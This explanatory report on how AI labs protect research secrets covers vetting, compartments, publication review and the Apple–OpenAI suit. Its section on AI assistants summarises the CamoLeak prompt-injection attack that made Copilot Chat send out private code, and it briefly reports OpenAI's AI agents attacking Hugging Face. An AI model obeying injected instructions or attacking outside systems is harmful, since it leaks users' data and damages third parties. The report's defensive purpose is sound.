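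Someone can copy a model through distillation just by using the product, without an insider's help, so stricter rules for employees would not prevent it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect this kind of copying.

Rivals can also match a model's performance without copying anything. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai released a model similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 within a week of Opus's launch in early 2026. According to the article, nothing suggests that Z.ai borrowed from Opus. A week is far too short to train such a model from scratch, so Z.ai must have been developing it in parallel, perhaps with quite different methods.

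Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* estimates that what an employee learns is about as useful as having outside information about AI from two and a half months in the future. This is an informal judgement, though it is similar to the median view among the lab staff its author asked. It also concerns information that helps someone understand where AI is going, which may be worth more or less than the details needed to build a model.

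The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has historically halved every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are *d* months out of date needs 2 to the power *d*/8 times as much computing power as the leader, so the rival's disadvantage grows exponentially with the length of the lead. The last column assumes that the cost of a training run rises in proportion to computing power.

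| Rival's methods are behind by | Computing power it needs | Extra cost of matching a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.24 times the leader's | $240 million |
| 4 months | 1.41 times | $410 million |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | $1.8 billion |
| 27 months | about 10 times | about $9 billion |
| 53 months | about 100 times | about $99 billion |

So Aschenbrenner's estimate of 10 to 100 times holds only if rivals stay more than two years behind. The public cases suggest a lead of months, at least for methods whose effects customers can see. Even a lead of months makes secrecy worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a lab, which easily justifies access lists and an insider-threat programme but is a much weaker argument for shielded buildings and on-site living quarters. However, the calculation uses an average rate, so it greatly understates the value of an exceptional discovery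 that rivals couldn't easily reproduce.

Security also slows research. If strict rules make a lab 10 per cent slower, the lab loses 1.2 months of progress a year relative to rivals that don't adopt them. That loss would cancel a gain of two and a half months from better secrecy in about two years. Aschenbrenner accepted that a slowdown of this size could hurt a single lab. He concluded that all American labs should accept the same restrictions, since keeping a lead at 90 per cent of the speed is better for the country than having everything stolen. That conclusion follows only if the restrictions would prevent most theft and rivals couldn't soon make the same discoveries themselves.

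Some rivals would also struggle to use a stolen method that helps only in a very large training run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. But companies with less computing power have a strong motive to look for more efficient methods.

Other objections to secrecy concern the public more than the lab. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that a company that secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the best human experts at every intellectual task, would increase the risk of people losing control of the system and of a few people gaining too much power. When only a small group knows what a system can do, fewer people can notice a dangerous flaw, and nobody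 outside can check how the group uses it. Secrecy can also shut out overseers without stopping spies. Soviet spies knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, when most members of the US Congress did not.

Delaney and Acharya share the concern that outsiders can't see the dangers of unreleased models, but they also want tighter security. They propose that the US government require labs to disclose information about their most capable internal systems, including how they use and protect them. Disclosure and security are compatible because a regulator mainly needs to know what a model can do and what went wrong in testing. It rarely needs the training recipe, which a competitor would want.

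The conflict between secrecy and safety work is harder to avoid inside a lab. Suppose a new training method makes models more likely to cheat on tests. A safety researcher who isn't on the access list for the method will see the cheating but may spend weeks looking for its cause. Putting some safety staff on the list for every major training change slightly raises the risk of a leak, but it helps the lab find such problems sooner.

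### Deciding what to publish

Publication is the one kind of disclosure that a lab can review in advance, and labs have become stricter about it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules, which Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises as a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Both articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they don't independently confirm it. The rules may also have changed since, particularly as Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reports that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind at the time, has become chair.

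A six-month publication delay makes sense for a method that rivals would take a year to find. If they would find it in two months, the lab loses the credit and gains very little. A reviewer therefore has to estimate how long rivals would take to find the results in each paper, and a fixed embargo will often be too long or too short.

Critics worry that the rest of science will lose out. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that under such rules DeepMind might not so readily release projects like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold 2, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. But a tool for biologists helps a rival chatbot company very little, so reviewers who considered who would gain from each paper could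 still approve its release.

A more serious complaint is that labs may use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. According to Sherwood News, former researchers said DeepMind had held back papers showing weaker performance by Google's own models and papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's. These papers don't necessarily contain training secrets. If a weakness affects safety, holding the paper back leaves users exposed to a problem the lab already knows about. A lab can reduce this danger by having people outside the product teams review safety findings, and by requiring those reviewers to name the specific method a paper would reveal before they can delay it.

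Strict review can also drive people away. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that in 2025 Meta added a further review for papers from FAIR, its fundamental research group. Some members saw this as a new restriction on their freedom to share their work. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the group, was unhappy enough to tell colleagues that perhaps he should resign as its chief scientist. Blocking a paper keeps one method unpublished for a while, but if the researcher leaves for a competitor as a result, the competitor gains someone who remembers that method and much else.

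## Vetting and onboarding new staff

A short access list protects a secret only if the people on it are who they claim to be and know what they must not share. Both are harder to ensure when many people start at once. The growing lab in the earlier worked example hired 2,450 people in a year, or about 47 a week. If a background check takes three weeks, about 140 of them are waiting for a result at any given time.

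### Screening candidates

In ordinary screening, a lab confirms a candidate's name, degrees and previous jobs, searches court records and checks references. It can also ask about outside interests, such as a company the candidate is founding or money from a foreign government. These checks stop people who invent a career or hide a second job. If screening takes four hours per person, the growing lab would spend 9,800 hours a year on it, the work of five or six full-time employees.

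When a lab is hiring fast, the most likely vetting failure is that people start work before their check results arrive, because managers want them to start quickly. A lab can detect this by counting the employees who already have access to research but whose checks are unfinished.

US law limits what an employer may ask and when. An employer that buys a background report needs the candidate's written permission, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. In California, most employers must make a conditional offer before they ask about criminal convictions. Federal law also bars most private companies from using lie detectors. So a California lab would normally make an offer conditional on the checks and finish them before the new hire's first day.

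Even thorough vetting reveals little about what someone will do later. A state that plants a candidate will choose one with a clean record, and an honest hire may be recruited years after joining. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and then passed two lie-detector tests. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he started uploading its files.

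Because spies are rare, most of the people flagged by vetting are likely to be innocent. Suppose that one hire in a thousand is a spy, and that deep vetting flags 80 per cent of spies and 5 per cent of honest people. (These rates are invented, and real vetting may well do worse.) Among 2,450 hires a year, it would flag about two spies and 122 innocent people, and it would miss a spy about every two years. A flag can justify another conversation or a slower start, but it is hardly enough to justify rejecting someone.

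### Nationality

US law mostly forbids labs from screening hires by nationality. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with four or more staff from rejecting US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. People on temporary work visas lack that protection, but the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars companies with 15 or more employees from discriminating against anyone by national origin. A lab can decide not to sponsor visas at all, but it can't sponsor a French researcher and turn down a Chinese one because of where she comes from.

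Employers may restrict a job to citizens where a law or government contract requires it. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can count as exporting it to their country, so the employer may need a licence. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt from this rule. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 over export checks that put extra demands on permanent residents. The Justice Department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that it discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying, but dropped the case in 2025.

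The main argument for considering nationality is that a government could pressure a researcher who has no wish to spy into doing so. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and a government can threaten relatives who still live under its control. Governments take this risk seriously when they grant security clearances, and a lab that expects attacks by a leading intelligence service might reasonably be just as cautious.

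However, nationality is a poor guide to whether any one person will leak research. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, was born in Wisconsin. A lab that screened by nationality would also lose many good researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) found that of the top AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the US. Some rejected candidates would do their research for a rival lab instead, and others would do it in China. Researchers who stayed at the lab might also be slower to report an approach from a foreign official if they expected their employer to treat them as suspects.

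The second argument seems stronger for a commercial lab, even leaving the law aside. The danger of pressure is real, but a lab can address it more directly by asking every new employee the same questions about outside obligations and giving everyone a confidential way to report threats. The lab would again be discriminating if it asked only Chinese-born staff about their families.

### False identities

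Background checks were not designed to catch remote applicants who use someone else's real record. North Korea has placed large numbers of technology workers in foreign companies this way, mostly to earn wages for the state. The worker applies under a stolen or borrowed American identity. An accomplice in the US receives the company laptop and keeps it running, so the worker can control it from abroad while appearing to be in the country.

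Christina Chapman ran such a "laptop farm" from her house in Arizona. Her operation helped workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. In 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Such schemes can also lead to data theft. In another case that year, prosecutors said that a worker's accomplice had taken export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

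In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains people to spot online scams, hired an impostor. He passed four video interviews and a background check using a real American's identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. Soon after his work laptop arrived, it began loading malicious software, and KnowBe4's security staff cut it off the same evening. The company said it lost no data, partly because new employees had very limited access.

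The best defence is to meet each person once before giving them access, compare their face with their identity document and hand over the laptop in person. If a tenth of the growing lab's hires work remotely and each trip costs $1,000, this comes to $245,000 a year, which is trivial for a company that spends $1 billion on one training run. Signs that an impostor may have been hired include a last-minute change of delivery address, remote-control software on a new laptop and a colleague whose camera never works. These checks do not stop a spy who applies under their own name.

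### Agreements and training

With a confidentiality agreement, honest staff know what they have promised and the lab has something to enforce, though the agreement can't stop anyone from talking. It also helps the lab show in court that it took reasonable steps to keep its research secret, which Anadolu explains is a condition of trade secret protection under US law.

*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, law firm advice by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, recommends that agreements define confidential information clearly. Apple's standard agreement, as Apple (2026) quotes it in a complaint against OpenAI, forbids employees to use or disclose proprietary information during or after their employment, or to let anyone else do so. According to Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*, OpenAI replies that Apple's definition covers nearly everything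 nonpublic that an employee learns, and so restricts ordinary professional skills. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but an agreement that makes everything secret is of little use to a new researcher who wants to know what she can discuss at dinner. An agreement should also state that it doesn't prevent lawful reports of wrongdoing.

A lab can easily get even 47 new hires a week to sign a confidentiality agreement, but few of them will read it closely, and some won't know later whether a batch size is secret. Training has to teach them what is secret, using examples from the lab's own work. A researcher may say, for instance, that her team studies reasoning, but not which kind of training data failed.

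New staff also need practice in recognising elicitation. FBI guidance describes several techniques that work well on researchers. One is to say something false and wait for a correction. Another is to offer a range ("I'd guess between ten and fifty thousand chips?") so that the listener narrows it down. A third is a fake job interview, in which a supposed recruiter asks about recent projects. This works particularly well in the AI industry because real recruiters contact researchers all the time.

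A short course may not achieve much. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) followed some 19,500 employees of a Californian health system and found that training made them only 1.7 per cent less likely to fall for fake emails. Training people to handle conversations may work better, but a lab shouldn't assume so. Giving 2,450 people two hours of training each takes 4,900 hours of their time, plus a senior researcher's time to prepare good examples. Whether people later ask questions or report odd approaches is a better measure of the training than attendance. If hundreds have joined and nobody has reported anything, the training has probably failed.

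### Widening access in stages

A lab can also wait before giving new hires access to its most valuable work. OpenAI was already limiting some projects to named staff in 2024, and a lab that keeps such lists can add new hires to them later.

If the growing lab's hires arrive evenly, about 600 people are in their first 90 days at any time, a fifth of its average headcount of 3,000. Withholding a secret from all of them, when everyone else knows it, would cut the expected number of leaks by a fifth if newcomers leak as often as other staff, and by 43 per cent if they leak three times as often. The actual reduction would be smaller, because new staff need some confidential information to do their jobs.

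The delay also slows newcomers' work. If it makes each of them 10 per cent less productive for 90 days, the lab loses about 60 person-years of work a year. That would be hard to justify as a defence against theft, because the evidence that new staff steal more is weak and a patient spy will wait. Staged access is more useful for giving the lab time to receive late background results and detect a false identity, and for giving people time to learn the rules before they know anything worth leaking.

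A schedule for giving new staff access to research fails through exceptions. A manager with a deadline asks for early access for one person, then for a whole team, and after six months the lab no longer follows the schedule. The lab should record each exception and who approved it.

### Secrets that arrive with new staff

A researcher hired from a rival may bring that rival's secrets with her. Some companies would quietly welcome this, but it exposes them to lawsuits and to court orders that restrict their products. Everyone who sees it happen, including people who will one day leave, also learns that taking secrets to a new job is normal.

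Counihan and colleagues advise companies to have new employees certify that they hold no confidential material from former employers. Secrets that new hires remember are harder to keep out than files, because the line between general skill and a particular secret is often unclear. Apple counts among its trade secrets the knowledge of which approaches its engineers tried and rejected. By that standard, a new hire who helpfully says "don't bother, we tried that at my last lab" could disclose a trade secret.

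A hiring company's legal risk from secrets that a recruit reveals depends heavily on whether it asked for them. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI, which alleged that an xAI engineer had revealed training techniques in a recruiting presentation. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, the judge held that a company doesn't legally acquire a secret just by passively receiving it. The company is in a much worse position if an interviewer asks for the secret, and Apple accuses OpenAI of asking for secrets in interviews.

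### Apple's complaint against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI, its subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026. The case is about consumer hardware, such as circuit boards, batteries and metal finishes, not AI research, although the complaint briefly mentions "AI-related materials" among files it alleges departing staff emailed to themselves. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

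Several of the allegations in the complaint concern job interviews. Tang Tan spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. According to the complaint, he used Apple's internal code names to ask candidates about unreleased products. He and his team allegedly told people who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell", including batteries and circuit boards. One candidate was surprised that anyone could take such things out of the office. OpenAI also required a "Technical Deep Dive" presentation with slides, and asked for design files and prototypes from recent work.

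The other main figure is Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop and told a colleague, Yu-Ting Peng, that he still had "another computer". In February he allegedly found that a software bug still let him into Apple's network storage, then downloaded dozens of files over several weeks, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages. Apple says he also told Peng what to study for her own OpenAI interview and how to copy files without alarming the security team, and advised her to use a private messaging app. She joined OpenAI in April.

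Apple also alleges that OpenAI coached recruits on how to leave Apple. OpenAI allegedly told them not to name their next employer, to avoid being walked out of the building immediately, and to refuse to sign anything at the exit interview. Tan and colleagues allegedly gave them an internal Apple document, marked "Need to Know", describing its security checks on departing staff.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), it says that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information, and that former Apple staff often keep access because Apple fails to remove it. It also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu, after he had left, to help them find files and remember decisions. In one exchange, someone at Apple called this "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread. The messages support OpenAI's claim that Apple employees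 started some of the contact, but they don't explain the alleged downloads or the advice to Peng.

The two companies even disagree about whether Apple gave a warning. Apple said it wrote in February and got no answer, while OpenAI says Apple's lawyer emailed the wrong person. The published emails show a more complicated exchange than either company describes. The lawyer wrote to OpenAI's general counsel about former Apple employees, then mistakenly sent him a second message, thanking him for a phone call. The lawyer said the call had been with one of those former employees and the message was meant for him. The general counsel asked Apple whether the lawyer really represented it, and Apple said yes. The published emails end there, and OpenAI says it heard nothing more for five months.

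In August OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. Its filing said that Tan had followed normal recruiting standards and that Liu had been trying to help a former colleague, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). As evidence, OpenAI submitted its interview guide and a website listing Apple code names. Apple replied that a judge can't consider such material at that stage, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). If the code names were already public, using one in an interview would look less damning, but asking about plans for an unreleased product would still be asking for a secret.

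The court's early decisions have mostly favoured Apple. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over its interview guides, checklists and Deep Dive presentations, but refused Apple early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power and batteries, according to TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026). A day later he said he was "highly likely" to grant an order against OpenAI. The company then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues and to copy the data on 14 employees' devices for examination, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, although Apple now says the court ordered it, and the judge can enforce the agreement.

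On 27 November OpenAI filed its own claims, including its allegation that the worker took files back to Apple. OpenAI says he also presented its projects to Apple's executives at Apple's request, according to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026). Apple says it has found no evidence for OpenAI's claims. On 30 November Apple asked to expand its suit. Apple now alleges that OpenAI stole at least 481 trade secrets and that Tan moved tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*.

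Whoever wins, the October order shows which documents a court will want to see. A lab can write its interview guide assuming that a rival's lawyers will read it. Candidates should solve a problem the lab has made up or discuss their published work. The guide should ban questions about unreleased projects and require interviewers to stop any candidate who starts to describe one. A candidate's former colleagues can best judge the candidate's skill, but they also know which questions would draw out a secret, so someone from another background should sit in.

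### A researcher's first 90 days

Suppose a lab hires a researcher who filtered training data at a rival. The lab wants her on its own filtering team but assigns her to model testing first. Each row of the hypothetical schedule below lists a type of access and, in the last column, the people who must sign before she gets it.

| Period | What she can use | What the lab withholds | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
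| Before day 1 | Nothing | Everything | The researcher, to certify that she has no files, devices or open accounts from her old job |
| Days 1 to 14 | Staff handbook, training and a laptop collected in person | All research code and documents | Personnel, once the background and identity checks are complete |
| Days 15 to 30 | The testing team's code, with a cap on downloads | Restricted projects and all data-filtering work | Her manager and the security team |
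| Days 31 to 60 | One restricted testing project | Other restricted projects and data filtering | Her manager and the project's owner |
| Days 61 to 90 | A second project, if her work requires it | Data filtering and the recipe for the next large training run | The second project's owner |
| After day 90 | Data filtering, following a review | The training recipe, unless her work requires it | The filtering team's head, a company lawyer and the security team |

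Keeping her away from data filtering protects both labs. Her memory of the rival's methods is freshest in these months, and if the filtering team improves its results just after she joins, it will struggle to prove that the idea was its own. The team should therefore keep dated notes of its experiments from before she arrived. The lab will go three months without the expertise it hired her for. It can drop this restriction for a researcher whose old job was unrelated to the new one.

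She may still let something slip. If she starts to describe the rival's filter at lunch, her colleagues should stop her and tell the company's lawyer which people were present, without repeating the details in a chat message that hundreds of people can read. Anyone who has heard enough to use it may have to stay off the filtering project for a while. She should also know not to answer questions from friends at her old lab, however harmless it seems. Liu's friendly, joking messages with his former colleagues are now evidence in a lawsuit.

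## Limiting what each person can see

A lab can keep a new researcher away from its data-filtering work for three months only if it has separated that work from everything else she uses. If the filtering team posts its results in a chat channel open to all technical staff, she will see them in her first week. To prevent this, the lab needs a compartment, a body of information open only to people on its access list. Compartments apply the need-to-know rule, under which people see only what their work requires.

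Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "the central organizing principle" for protecting insights. The specialists RAND consulted strongly agreed that labs need compartments.

### Building a compartment

The lab first decides where to draw the boundaries between compartments. It might separate new network designs from methods of processing training data, or research prototypes from the systems that customers use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer these as examples and don't recommend a number of compartments, because labs are organised so differently. A lab's own records, such as file-access logs, can help it choose the boundaries. Two teams that open each other's files every day probably belong in the same compartment, since a boundary between them would need constant exceptions.

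The compartment also has to include every copy of the secret, down to the chat threads and the slides made for executives.

Each compartment needs one named owner who decides who may join. The head of the research team is usually the best choice, because a security officer can't judge whether an engineer needs the recipe. But research heads like to help their colleagues, so the security team should see each approval and be able to question it.

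Each compartment's owner keeps its access list. At RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop insiders and organised criminals, the list records what each person may open, and the lab regularly checks it against the permissions in its software. Each compartment has a meaningless codeword, so that the title of a meeting doesn't give away its subject. Members sign a confidentiality agreement that mentions the codeword, and they learn what they may tell people outside.

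Software then has to enforce the list. If the lab links the list to its login system, deleting a name ends that person's access to the code, documents and chat channels at the same time. System administrators' access needs particular care, because they can often open everything and may outnumber the researchers on a short list. The RAND report suggests giving them extra access for one task at a time and having it expire automatically. At level 4, the lab also encrypts each compartment with separate keys, so that an administrator of one can't read another.

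Some information still has to leave the compartment. Someone inside writes a version without the secret details, the owner approves it, and the system records what was shared and where it went. These records can reveal a person who is collecting a little from many compartments.

The last step is to remove access from people who no longer need it. Labs easily neglect this because nobody complains about having too much access. If an access list starts with 60 people and gains five a month with no removals, it will have 180 after two years. At an illustrative rate of one leak per thousand people per year, the chance of a leak within a year rises from 5.8 to 16.5 per cent.

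People who lose access will miss later improvements, but they still remember what they have read. So for small secrets, the owner's decision to admit someone matters more than any later review.

### Dr Chen's request

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels differ by following one request from Dr Chen, a fictional researcher who prepares training data. Another team at her lab has found a recipe that trains models with much less computing power than competitors need. She wants to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of data, so her team can decide which data to prioritise next.

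| Protection | What Dr Chen does and obtains | What an attacker with her access obtains |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop | The full recipe, which is also available through the account of anyone else in the channel |
| Level 1 | She logs in securely, opens the other team's files and reads the full recipe | The full recipe and every other team's research |
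| Level 2 | She asks her manager, who asks the other team's head, who sends a summary of how results vary with the data | Her own team's files and the summary |
| Level 3 | The compartment's owner approves a summary without the techniques or settings, and the system logs the transfer | The same, but requests to several compartments would set off an alert |
| Level 4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy | The same, even with control of all her team's servers, and a leaked copy would be traceable to her |
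| Level 5 | She applies through an office because she doesn't know who is on the other team, and a courier brings the summary on a storage device | The same, and the attacker must start a separate operation to reach the other team |

What Dr Chen can see changes most between levels 1 and 2, and that change needs no special technology. She gets a summary at every level from 2 up, and the higher levels make it harder for her, or someone using her account, to get anything else. But level 2 depends on managers' judgement, and a busy team head may find it quicker to send the whole recipe than to write a summary.

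The example is also simpler than most real requests. A summary good enough to guide her choice of data would also be useful to a competitor, and a series of summaries might let her work out much of the recipe. If the summary leaves out the fact she needs, she has to ask again. The recipe team could instead test her proposed data mixes and send back only the scores. This would take more computing power, but it would answer her actual question and reveal less about the method.

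### OpenAI's forum, tents and shared code

In 2023, a hacker took design information from an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their research, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told its staff that April but did not announce the breach publicly or alert the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee at the time, then sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

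A lab that guards only its code and weights would leave a forum like this unprotected. Researchers use it to explain things to each other in plain language, including what failed and why, and a thief may find these explanations easier to use than the code.

OpenAI began to strengthen its security in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, and moved faster after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The Financial Times reported the changes that July, citing several unnamed people close to the company. The main change was "information tenting". Only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or join conversations about it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

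While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, under the code name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the same tent before discussing it in an open office, according to Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025). This rule protects against leaks through conversation, which software can't stop, although the secrecy may have made other staff more curious about the project.

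OpenAI also moved some of its technology onto machines not connected to outside networks. Retellings of the newspaper's report differ on how much it moved. SiliconANGLE mentions "portions" of the infrastructure, while Cryptopolitan says it was much of the company's proprietary technology. Other systems could connect to the internet only with specific approval, mainly to keep model weights from leaving. Some rooms in the San Francisco office required a fingerprint to enter. OpenAI also vetted staff more thoroughly. *OpenAI is ramping up security*, in The Decoder, adds that the company tightened entry to its data centres. It had also hired Dane Stuckey, formerly of the data company Palantir, as head of information security, and added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the US National Security Agency, to its board.

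These measures don't fit their reported trigger very well. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which an outsider can do without access to any tented project. OpenAI has denied that it was reacting to a single incident. In *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, Wilkins suggests that OpenAI may also have been responding to Meta, which was then offering OpenAI researchers signing bonuses reportedly as high as nine figures. Tenting would help much more against poaching, because researchers who leave can take only the secrets they have seen.

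The tents did not cover everything. In November 2026, Reuters reported complaints from five people familiar with OpenAI's security. Some of the complaints dated from before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone who could open the company's code could also see the technical details of many projects. According to Mediafax's Romanian summary, *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, much of the code was in one shared repository, and some research notes were available on GitHub, a site for storing code, and on Slack, a chat service.

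OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems and that the shared repository excludes its model weights and some of its critical information. Both accounts can be true, because a company can restrict access to a handful of projects and still leave hundreds of useful techniques where thousands of people can read them. Whether that is a serious weakness depends on what is in the shared code.

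Sharing code within a company lets engineers reuse each other's work and fix a fault everywhere it occurs. Google has long kept most of its software in one repository, and its engineers wrote in 2016 that all full-time engineers could see more than 99 per cent of the files. Google could still restrict files containing business-critical algorithms, and a frontier lab has to get this kind of restriction right.

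In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company limits how many people know each of its methods for getting more out of the same computing power. This means very few staff could leak all of the methods, though some could still leak one.

OpenAI made further changes in August 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of The Indian Express's unnamed sources. The same month, after its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had removed some shared services and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that a person or program keeps even when not using it. OpenAI made these changes to contain its models, not to stop staff from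 leaking, but reducing standing privileges also limits what someone with a stolen account can open.

### AI assistants that can read everything

An access list can fail even when every folder has the right permissions, because employees increasingly search for information through an AI assistant. A typical assistant answers a question by searching an index of the company's code and documents and giving the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. If the search uses the assistant's permissions instead of the employee's, the model may receive text that the employee could not open.

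Suppose Dr Chen asks the assistant why a recent training run was so cheap. It finds the restricted recipe and explains it in two paragraphs, leaving out the title and the "restricted" label. She has done nothing wrong and may not realise that she has learned a secret. The recipe's access list still has 60 names, but in practice anyone who can use the assistant can learn the recipe.

The problem is harder to fix if the lab has trained the assistant on all its code. The model can then suggest a line from a restricted file while someone is typing, without a search step where the lab could check permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend that, from level 2 onwards, a lab review any use of secret material for training and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary. A lab with several compartments may need a separate model for each of its most sensitive ones.

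Outsiders can also exploit an assistant. In a 2025 demonstration, researchers used a flaw called CamoLeak to make Copilot Chat, GitHub's coding assistant, send out code and passwords from private repositories. They did this through prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text that the assistant will read. The same attack could expose far more if the assistant can read every compartment.

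Even an AI assistant that respects permissions raises the risk, because it makes existing access much more useful. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden recorder had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The Indian Express's account doesn't suggest that the tool showed him anything he lacked permission to see, so it may only have saved him a long search.

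Many companies leave old documents open to all staff and implicitly rely on nobody having time to read them. An AI assistant can read thousands in an afternoon, so a lab should review its permissions before connecting one to its files.

The basic fix is to search only what the person asking is allowed to see, and to check their permissions each time, since they may have left a project that morning. An answer should also keep the restrictions of every document it draws on. If an engineer who belongs to two compartments asks for a summary of her week, the summary may combine secrets from both, so it should not go to a colleague who belongs to only one. Requiring her to use a separate session for each compartment is simpler, though she will find it inconvenient.

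A lab can easily test a compartment by putting an invented fact in a restricted document, then asking the assistant about it from an account without access. If the fact appears in the answer, the compartment isn't working.

At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also ban coding assistants that send material to an outside company. This would be hard on most businesses, but a frontier lab can run its own model on its own machines instead.

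### Customers and contractors

Labs also share secrets with people they don't employ. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later anyone could download them. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to come from the French company Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had marked the copy, which can help a company trace a leak, but a company can't retrieve a file after thousands of people have downloaded it.

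Data contractors can reveal how a lab trains its models, even though they don't normally hold the weights. These companies hire people to write and grade training examples, and the instructions they give these workers show which skills a lab wants to improve and what it counts as a good answer. In June 2025 Business Insider found thousands of pages of project documents from Scale AI, a large data contractor, that anyone with the link could open. Some concerned confidential work for Google, Meta and xAI. Scale AI said it would investigate, and it stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

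That exposure probably began because a public link is the easiest way to give instructions to thousands of temporary workers. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists for similar work. In spring 2026 it confirmed a breach through malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used free software package. Meta reportedly paused its work with the company. Mercor had several leading labs as clients, so an attacker who got in could hope to learn about all of them at once.

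A lab can treat each contractor as a separate compartment. It can host the instructions on its own systems, give each worker a personal login that expires when the project ends, and leave the lab's name off the documents. It can also divide a sensitive task between two contractors so that neither sees its purpose, although both will then understand the work less well and may produce worse data. Contracts matter too, but they can't make information secret again once it has reached the press.

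### What compartments cost

In the best-known complaint about OpenAI's tents, a person told the Financial Times, "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said this later improved, as OpenAI gave more people access to the things they needed without also giving them access to other things. The early tents may have been too big. If a project has only one access list, its owner must either refuse an engineer who needs one file or show her the whole project. Smaller compartments and written summaries solve that problem, but someone then has to maintain more lists and write the summaries.

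Summaries take fairly little staff time. Suppose a lab makes 100 transfers a week and each takes a researcher three hours. That is 15,600 hours a year, or the work of about nine people, which a lab of 4,000 can spare. Waiting for answers may be a bigger problem. If Dr Chen's team needs four answers, one after another, to choose its data and each takes three days, the choice takes more than two working weeks.

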